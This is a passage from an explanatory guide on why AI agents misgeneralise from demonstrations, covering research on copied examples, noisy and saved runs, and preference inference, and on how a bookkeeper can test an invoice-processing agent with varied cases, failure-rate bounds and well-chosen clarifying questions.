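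Longer examples give a model much more to copy. In *From Harm to Help*, Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025) gave five reasoning models worked solutions to problems similar to the one being tested. The solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. On the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, giving a model one solution lowered its accuracy by roughly 6 to 16 points, and giving it three lowered accuracy by up to 35. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, three solutions lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points.

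The paper blames two kinds of error. In one, the model treats the new problem as the old one and copies its steps. The paper's example of this is weak because the copied step was correct, even if the model reached it for a bad reason. Both problems used the digits 1 to 8, and the model carried over the idea of splitting them into two groups that each add up to 18. The new problem was about eight-digit numbers divisible by 22, and each set of alternate digits in such a number must add up to 18.

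In the other kind of error, the model doesn't transfer the useful part of the method. In one case, the worked solution handled a rule by listing the forbidden pairs of neighbours. The new problem had 16 chairs in a row and required that nobody sit between two other people, so the model should have listed forbidden groups of three. Instead, it banned any two people from sitting next to each other. With eight people, that leaves nine possible sets of occupied chairs instead of the correct 2,907.

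The proposed remedy, I2S, separates learning from the example and solving the problem:

1. The model lists how the example's question and the new question are similar and different.
2. It uses this list to extract the parts of the example's method that should carry over.
3. It solves the new problem from those notes, without seeing the worked solution.

A longer version then has the model criticise and revise its reasoning. These are the AIME scores, with two methods that use no examples for comparison:

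| Model | One attempt | Majority of three attempts | I2S | I2S with revision | Majority of 32 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 42.0 | 46.7 | 48.0 | 51.3 | 52.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 50.0 | 51.3 | 54.0 | 60.0 | 62.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 36.0 | 39.3 | 41.3 | 42.7 | 44.7 |

I2S turns a harmful example into a mildly helpful one, but much of the gain may come from extra computation. Taking the most common of three answers achieves most of the same gain for two of the models, and taking the most common of 32 beats the longer version of I2S on all three models. GPT-4.1 gained more, rising from 34% to 48%.

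In the invoice job, an agent that follows the nearest example would post a credit note from Norden as a bill. The credit note has the same logo, layout and supplier name as an invoice, but it means that Norden owes the firm money. Names or figures from an old invoice in a new entry are an even clearer sign of copying, like Ministral's answers to the wrong problem. The bookkeeper can use the first step of I2S by having the agent state how each document differs from the example before it posts anything.

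### Irrelevant steps and details

Every demonstration contains details that matter only in that one case. *DICE* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) divides a demonstration's contents into knowledge that transfers to the new task and noise that doesn't. An agent sees both, so the noise can influence what it does next.

One method chooses new examples at every step of a task. A small language model summarises the useful knowledge in each stored example and in the agent's current situation, and the software picks the examples that match best. For instance, if the agent searches Wikipedia and gets "Could not find", it receives an example in which another run recovered after getting the same message. With GPT-3.5-turbo, this raised a simple agent's score from 32.1% to 41.4% on questions that require several searches, and from 57.5% to 67.9% on simulated household tasks. More elaborate agents gained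 7 to 8 points.

These gains are good evidence for choosing relevant examples, but weaker evidence that noise caused the earlier failures. The theory includes a penalty for irrelevant content, but the working version treats this penalty as equal for all examples, so it doesn't affect which ones are chosen. The selected examples also go into the prompt whole, with their noise.

An agent misled this way takes steps that serve no purpose in the new task. If the bookkeeper answered an email halfway through her recording, her agent might open the inbox halfway through every batch. She can cut the email from the recording, or split the recording into short procedures and give the agent only the one for its current stage.

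### Saved mistakes come back

Many agents save their own runs and use them as examples later, which turns yesterday's mistakes into today's demonstrations. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, found that the more closely a new task resembled a saved one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the saved output. This is useful if the saved run was right. They compared four policies for what to keep, mostly using GPT-4o-mini:

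| Runs the agent kept | Questions about medical records | Driving | Detecting network attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the starting examples | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every run | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Runs that passed a check against the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Saving everything was worse than saving nothing on the first two tasks and made no real difference on the third. The strict check, which stands in for a person who reviews every run, gave the best results, and it saved less than half as many medical records runs as saving everything did. Xiong and colleagues also tried deleting saved runs that had led to poor results. With the strict check, this raised accuracy on network attacks to 67.7%, but with the language model as judge it lowered accuracy to 53.1%, evidently because a poor judge can remove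 good examples along with the bad.

Position matters for bad examples as well as good ones. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026), models inferred a rule, such as an arithmetic operation, from several examples, one of which was wrong. The models didn't treat all positions in the list equally.

Deleting a faulty rule may not get rid of it. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a cycle they call error reproduction. Suppose the agent once guessed the rule "flag invoices over £2,500" and flagged a £7,200 furniture invoice. The bookkeeper deletes the rule, but the saved run still shows a large invoice being flagged. When the agent next looks through its past runs for lessons, it can infer the same rule again.

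To test whether agents should keep such lessons, the researchers compared two versions of their system. Both could use past runs to write guidance for the current task, but one then discarded the guidance and the other stored it for later. On household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 26.7% when it stored it. The difference was smaller for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model on these tasks, which succeeded 96.0% of the time when it discarded the guidance and 92.7% when it stored it. Both models also did better in a simulated online shop when they discarded the guidance.

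This is strong evidence against letting an agent accumulate rules that nobody has checked, but the evidence for the cycle is only a correlation between flawed older rules and flawed newer ones. The results don't count against skills that a person has read and edited, because nobody reviewed the rules in these tests. If a mistake returns after the bookkeeper has corrected the skill, she should also find and delete any saved runs that contain it.

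### A good plan that fails at one action

A demonstration can teach an agent the right plan but leave it unable to carry out some of the steps. In *JustRUA*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control a simulated two-armed robot by choosing where to move each gripper. For each task, they gave the model an expert's successful run, either as 16 still images or as a written log of positions and commands.

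| | No demonstration | Images | Written log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 100 | 38.0 | 39.9 | 35.2 |
| Objects passed between arms via the table | 9 | 15 | 13 |
| Dropped objects | 26 | 20 | 17 |
| Collisions between the arms | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Grasps that closed on nothing | 47 | 50 | 53 |

The counts come from one attempt at each of 42 tasks, and the scores come from 111 attempts at the same tasks. The demonstrations clearly changed what the robot did, but its grasps missed as often as before, and neither score was clearly different from the score without a demonstration.

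In one task, the robot had to flip a mahjong tile and add it to a row, which it couldn't do with one arm. Without a demonstration, it never passed the tile to the other arm. With either kind of demonstration, it copied the handover. The expert in the demonstration then held the tile upright to push it into place, but the robot didn't copy that grip, knocked over the row and scored zero. Giving the model estimates of how far away things were improved grasping much more than demonstrations did, cutting missed grasps from 41 to 16. To avoid those misses, the robot needed better information about the scene in front of it, which another recording couldn't supply.

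Demonstrations can help with fine actions if the agent sees the right detail at the right moment. In *Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot*, Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026) also used GPT-6 Astra, but let it call a separate trained program to grasp things. On their hardest set of long tasks, the agent succeeded 72% of the time with written notes from earlier attempts. Adding still images raised this to 74%, and adding the whole video lowered it to 66%. When the agent could open a short clip of the step it was on, it succeeded 84% of the time. For example, after failing to grip a coffee pot from above, it watched the clip of that grasp and took the pot by its handle. Each figure comes from only 50 or 100 attempts, so some differences may be luck. In the runs that failed, the agent opened about 21 clips on average and kept getting stuck at the same kind of step.

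A recording can teach an office agent to compare an invoice with a purchase order, but it won't help the agent read a blurred total. A recorded plan can also make an agent worse at tasks it could already do, as happened with four tasks in UI-Mate. A bookkeeper whose agent always fails at the same action should show that action in close-up, give the agent a better tool for it, or do it herself.

### What someone does and what she wants

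Suppose an agent avoids all these errors and can predict exactly which invoices the bookkeeper will flag. It still may not know which ones she wants flagged, because it can't tell her decisions from her mistakes. Here are three explanations for the same behaviour:

| What she wants | How well she does it | What she does |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on Norden's invoices only | Perfectly | Flags Norden's invoices only |
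| Flags on Norden's invoices and all other very large ones | She always overlooks the other large ones | Flags Norden's invoices only |
| Flags on everything except Norden's invoices | She always does the opposite of what she wants | Flags Norden's invoices only |

These explanations predict the same click on every invoice, so a well-chosen invoice can't show which one is right the way it can for candidate rules.

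Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. Let R be a person's goals, expressed as a score for each outcome, and let p be the way she turns goals into actions. An observer sees only her behaviour, p(R). If p always chooses the action with the highest score and q always chooses the one with the lowest, then

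p(R) = q(−R)

so someone who pursues a goal perfectly behaves exactly like someone who has the opposite goal and gets everything backwards. Many other combinations of goals and abilities also produce the same behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour isn't enough to identify her goals. Any full account of her goals and abilities also determines her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that behaviour. An absurd account can be almost that short, because it needs only that description plus a phrase such as "and she wanted to do exactly that". A realistic account, which includes her actual goals and errors, is no simpler and may well be longer.

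The observer therefore needs some assumption that doesn't come from the behaviour. In practice, even a modest one helps a lot. Suppose the agent assumes that the bookkeeper gets each invoice right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that she does the opposite of what she wants on ten invoices in a row is then 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. Each large invoice she leaves unflagged also multiplies the odds of the first explanation over the second by 19. But that calculation fails if she has a consistent blind spot, because her mistakes are then not independent.

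A few words from the user can remove the blind spot. "Large invoices from other suppliers don't need the manager" rules out the second explanation, provided the agent assumes that she knows what she wants and means what she says. Both assumptions are reasonable for a colleague or an agent to make. Si and colleagues got better results by adding reasons, which also suggests that a brief reason can help a lot, although their experiment tested which pattern the user meant and not whether the user had made mistakes.

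The proof is therefore not much of an obstacle in office work, where people can assume that a bookkeeper isn't doing everything backwards. Small mistakes are a more realistic problem. She might scroll through 200 suppliers because she doesn't know about the search box, and an agent could take this for a firm preference. She should tell the agent which steps were mistakes and which it may improve.

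### From symptom to remedy

More than one cause can be present at once, so it is best to change one thing and rerun the cases that went wrong.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes on new cases share a feature, such as a large amount | The agent took an accidental detail for the rule | Write down the rule and the reason, and add an example without that detail |
| The agent explains the recording perfectly but fails on live work | It took a result of the action for its cause | Hide the result, use screenshots from before the click and vary the starting conditions |
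| Names, figures or steps from an old case appear in a new one | The cases look alike, so it copied the nearest example | Have it list the differences first, then work from notes without the example |
| It does things that serve no purpose | The demonstration contains irrelevant steps | Cut them out, and show only the part needed for the current stage |
| A mistake returns after a correction | A saved run still contains the mistake | Delete the run as well as the rule, and save only runs that someone has checked |
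| The plan is right but the same action keeps failing | The demonstration lacks detail, or the agent can't perform the action | Show the action in close-up, provide a better tool or leave that step to a person |
| It repeats a person's slip or slow route | It took a mistake or habit for a preference | Say which steps were mistakes and which it may change |

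## Testing what the agent has learned

The bookkeeper can catch many of these problems before the agent works on the real ledger, but not by rerunning her ten recorded invoices. An agent could pass that test with any rule that fits the recording, or by memorising the positions of the flagged invoices.

A rerun can at least show whether the agent is consistent. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may succeed at a task once and then fail at the same one. The paper traces this to randomness during a run, ambiguity in the task and changes in the agent's approach from one run to the next. Average scores can hide the problem, as *UI-Mate* also notes. An agent that always gets the same half of the invoices right averages 50%, and so does one that gets each invoice right half the time. The bookkeeper could work with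 the first agent once she knew which half to check.

### A test plan for the invoice skill

She should write down the correct result of each test before she runs it, because a neat ledger is easy to accept afterwards, even if it is wrong. In LegacyWorld, Reintjes and colleagues use a recording to show how someone attempts a workflow and a separate task contract to define the correct end state.

The simplest plan starts with one recorded invoice, Norden's NF-2043 for £4,180, and changes one thing at a time in the test ledger:

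| What changes | Test | Right result |
|---|---|---|
| One value | NF-2043 for £640, with a matching purchase order | Flag it and post £640 |
| The supplier | The same invoice from another haulage firm that has an account | Post it without a flag |
| Irrelevant features | A Norden invoice with a new logo, different goods and 30 days to pay | Flag it and post it |
| An expected item is missing | An invoice with no purchase order | Skip it and tell her |
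| The layout | The ledger in a narrower window, sorted by supplier | The same flags and entries as before |
| There is a reason to stop | A Birch invoice with new bank details | Skip it and tell her |

The £640 invoice catches an agent that flags by size or copies an old figure. The missing purchase order exposes a gap in her skill, which covers totals that differ but not orders that don't exist. She should also try a batch with no Norden invoices, where the right number of flags is zero. (Work2Skill's changed requirements and UI-Mate's variant demonstrations use the same principle, since the new task differs from the recorded one.)

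The agent may need to stop more than once if the reply to its question is also faulty. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) includes tasks with missing or invalid information, in which the agent has to notice the problem and contact a simulated user. In one, the user responds with a new certificate, and the agent should check that too and object if its details look suspicious. Similarly, the bookkeeper could answer a query about a wrong total with a "corrected" invoice that still doesn't match the purchase order, in which case the agent should stop again.

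*Skill Coverage* (2026) proposes tracking which of a skill's instructions and branches the tests have exercised. This is useful because ordinary trial runs can miss some of them. Her skill, for example, skips an invoice if there is no account, the bank details are new or the total differs from the order, and a week of correct invoices from known suppliers would test none of these rules. The paper also reports that emphasising the instructions agents had failed to follow recovered 16.0% of failed tasks. So if a test fails, she should check whether the skill already covers the case before adding another rule.

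Some tests need to check the agent's steps as well as its result. An agent that never opens the purchase order can still produce a correct ledger if the totals happen to match. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* (2026) describes tests that catch such omissions, including one that checks whether an agent read a database back before allocating anything.

### How much a clean result proves

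Suppose the agent fails on a fraction p of invoices, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Independent trials with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

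An agent that fails on 26% of invoices would still process ten in a row correctly one time in 20. With twelve invoices a week, it would make about three mistakes weekly. By the same one-in-20 standard, 30 trials without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate at 10%, which would still mean more than one mistake a week. A single failure in those 30 trials raises the bound to about 15%.

These figures hold only if the trials are independent, and near-identical variants aren't. Suppose the bookkeeper makes 30 copies of a large Norden invoice and changes only the invoice number. If the agent has learned to flag large invoices, it will pass all 30 for the same wrong reason. She has in effect tested the rule once, and one clean trial gives an upper bound of 95%. If she uses five copies each of six different kinds of invoice, and the kind determines whether the agent succeeds, she has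 six trials and a bound of 39%.

Repeating a case is still worthwhile if she wants to know how reliably the agent handles it, but repetition gives her little evidence of how the agent handles the others.

The trials also have to be a random sample of the work. The cases in the test plan are deliberately awkward, so they help expose wrong rules but can't show how often the agent will fail in a normal week. To estimate that rate, she could draw 30 invoices at random from last year's files and run each in a fresh session, so that a mistake in one run can't affect the next. If she then edits the skill to fix a failure, she needs a new sample, because she has fitted the skill to the old one.

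Few people will run 299 trials to get the bound on the failure rate down to 1%, and even 1% may be too high for payments. The user would do better to keep approving the steps she can't undo.

### Tools that show or question the agent's rule

The test plan works only if the bookkeeper can think of the likely misreadings. Software can find some of them by checking where candidate programs give different results, as Gulwani's spreadsheet prototype did.

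*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) tested two ways of showing these disagreements to users. The tool, FlashProg, learned to extract data from a document after the user highlighted a few examples. In the browsing version, users saw the program in English and could click on any part to see up to five alternatives. They could also see how many highlights each would add or remove.

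In the questioning version, FlashProg made ten alternatives to its top-ranked program by replacing parts of it, ran them on the document and found places where the results differed. It then prompted the user to choose what to highlight there. For a list of authors, the choices might be "D. Richards", "C. D. Richards" or no highlight. FlashProg added the answer as a new example and learned the program again. No field in the study took more than five rounds.

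Twenty-nine people completed three tasks, one with each version and one with a basic interface that had neither feature. The files contained traps, such as a laboratory log in which the obvious program missed one of five experiments. The researchers counted errors at places they had chosen beforehand. People made fewer errors with questions than with the basic interface (p = 0.01), and probably fewer with browsing (p = 0.06). The paper calls both results significant, although the second is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Neither feature measurably slowed people down, and the two didn't differ significantly.

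The difference in use was clearer. Twenty-seven people used the questions when they had them, but only 13 opened the program view, and nine of those 13 didn't report using its alternatives. Mayer and colleagues suggest that browsing may have reduced errors just because people spent more time looking at the screen. An agent that asks questions is therefore a safer choice than one that relies on the user to inspect its rule. But FlashProg asked only about text in the user's document, and an agent that has to handle next week's invoices would also need to invent cases to ask about.

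An older method looks for outliers and needs no rival programs. Miller and Myers (2001), in *Outlier finding*, used it in LAPIS, a text editor that learns a pattern from examples and highlights everything that matches. According to Mayer and colleagues, LAPIS describes each match by a list of yes-or-no features and measures its distance from the median match, weighting some features more than others. The editor can then point the user to the strangest matches.

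Suppose the agent flags 20 invoices, and 19 have Norden's logo and a haulage charge. The other is from Elder Print and mentions Norden only as the delivery company. If all features have equal weight, the Elder Print invoice is √2, or about 1.4, from the median because it differs on two features. The bookkeeper would check that invoice first and find the mistake. However, a genuine Norden invoice with an unusual layout might stand out just as much. If the agent flagged every large invoice, the unwanted flags might be too common to stand out.

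Newer tools use a language model to write the questions. *Dango* (Chen, Case and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool for cleaning up tables. The user demonstrates some edits, adds instructions if necessary and answers multiple-choice questions about anything unclear. For example, if the user asks it to delete rows with "an excessive amount" of missing data, Dango asks for the threshold.

Thirty-eight people each did three tasks, one with each of three versions of Dango. All three accepted demonstrations and chat messages:

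| Version | First script was wrong |
|---|---|
| Summary of the script | 57% |
| Editable list of steps | 49% |
| Editable list of steps, plus questions | 34% |

The last two versions differ only in the questions, so this is good evidence that the questions helped. The questions also cut the average time by 32%, to three and a half minutes, even though people had to answer about one per task. In a separate trial on 24 tasks, two of the researchers chose one of the offered answers about three-quarters of the time and typed their own for the rest. A question without an "other" option could therefore lead users to choose a rule they don't want.

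*ValiAssist* shows its inferred rule in "when-then" form, which for the bookkeeper would be "when the supplier is Norden Freight, then flag the invoice". When the rule runs on a new case, ValiAssist shows which conditions matched and highlights the evidence. Sixteen instructors tried to repair faulty rules with this tool and with a version that used ordinary sentences. Their repaired rules were right on 77% of test cases with ValiAssist and 32% with the sentence version.

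That is a large improvement, but in a separate test of 240 cases, the rules the tool first inferred from single edits correctly identified whether a change was needed only 68% of the time. The tool used GPT-4o, and a current model would probably do better. In *Just Like This* (2026), users who demonstrate movements to graphics software can also preview and revise what it inferred.

The bookkeeper can get some of the same benefit from an ordinary agent. She can ask it, before it changes anything, for a table that lists each invoice, the proposed action, the rule behind it and the words on the invoice that triggered the rule.

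### Choosing the most useful question

Whether the agent is asking the bookkeeper what she meant or she is testing what it learned, the best next case is one on which the remaining rules disagree. Suppose four rules remain, with these probabilities after any Bayesian updating:

- Flag invoices over £2,500: 30%
- Flag invoices from Norden: 30%
- Flag invoices from any haulage firm: 20%
- Flag invoices due within seven days: 20%

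For each possible test invoice, add up the probabilities of the rules that would flag it. If the total is q, the expected information from the answer, in bits, is

−q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

A result that is certain in advance gives zero bits, and an even split gives one, the most that a yes-or-no answer can provide.

| Test invoice | Chance of a flag | Expected information |
|---|---|---|
| Norden, £4,900, due in 7 days | 100% | 0 bits |
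| Window cleaner, £90, due in 3 days | 20% | 0.72 bits |
| Office furniture, £7,200, due in 30 days | 30% | 0.88 bits |
| Norden, £640, due in 30 days | 50% | 1 bit |

The small Norden invoice is the best first test. If the agent flags it, only the Norden and haulage rules remain possible, and a small invoice from another haulage firm with 30 days to pay will distinguish them. If the agent doesn't flag it, the furniture invoice will distinguish the other two rules. This order always identifies the rule in two tests, whereas starting with the window cleaner's invoice can take three. She would learn nothing from testing the large Norden invoice, which most resembles the recording.

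Choosing questions well matters more as the number of possible programs grows. In his doctoral thesis, Mayer proves that for one class of programs, which turn tree-shaped data into text, choosing well makes the number of questions grow linearly instead of cubically.

An agent can learn more from a multiple-choice question than from a yes-or-no one. If it asks the bookkeeper which of the four rules she meant, it can learn from one answer which of them, if any, is right, provided that the list includes "something else". When she tests the agent, she shouldn't rely on asking it which rule it learned, because its description may not match what it does.

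Some questions are worth testing first even when the manager can be fairly sure of the result, because a mistake would be expensive. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the agent will add needless flags, each of which takes her two minutes to clear, and a 2% chance that it will accept forged bank details and cost the firm £7,200. Testing for needless flags would be more informative, but the expected loss from the forgery is £144, so she should test for that first. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) is about choosing clarifying questions by their value in this sense.

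### When to test again

A passing result applies only to the combination of skill, model and software that was tested. *Continuous Process-Level Evaluation for Evolving Enterprise AI Agent Skills* recommends rerunning the tests whenever someone revises the skill, deploys a new model or changes a tool the agent calls. Its tests contain placeholders and look up the current values when they run. The bookkeeper could likewise write "the newest Norden invoice" instead of "NF-2043", so the test still works next month. She would still have to change the expected result if the firm changed its policy.

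How much she needs to rerun depends on what changed:

| Change | Tests to rerun |
|---|---|
| The ledger's interface | The layout test, and one invoice from start to finish |
| The model | The whole plan and a new random sample |
| A rule in the skill | Cases on both sides of that rule, and one for each other rule |
| Another skill used in the same job | Cases that use both skills |
| The firm's policy or suppliers | The affected cases, with new expected results |

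A new model needs the most testing because it may interpret the same sentences differently. A weaker model may also benefit much less from the same skill, as happened in Work2Skill.

Skills that work separately can also fail together. *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) studied simple digit-handling skills trained into models' weights. Seventy of the 72 trained versions would have passed a test on their own, but every pair interfered when a model had to use both in one call. Written skills may not behave the same way, but the result is a good reason to test them in the combinations the job requires. If the bookkeeper has separate skills for renaming and posting, she should run at least one invoice through both.

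Software providers don't always announce their changes, so she could also run the same few test cases every month. Whenever the agent makes a mistake on a real invoice, she should add a copy of that invoice to the tests.
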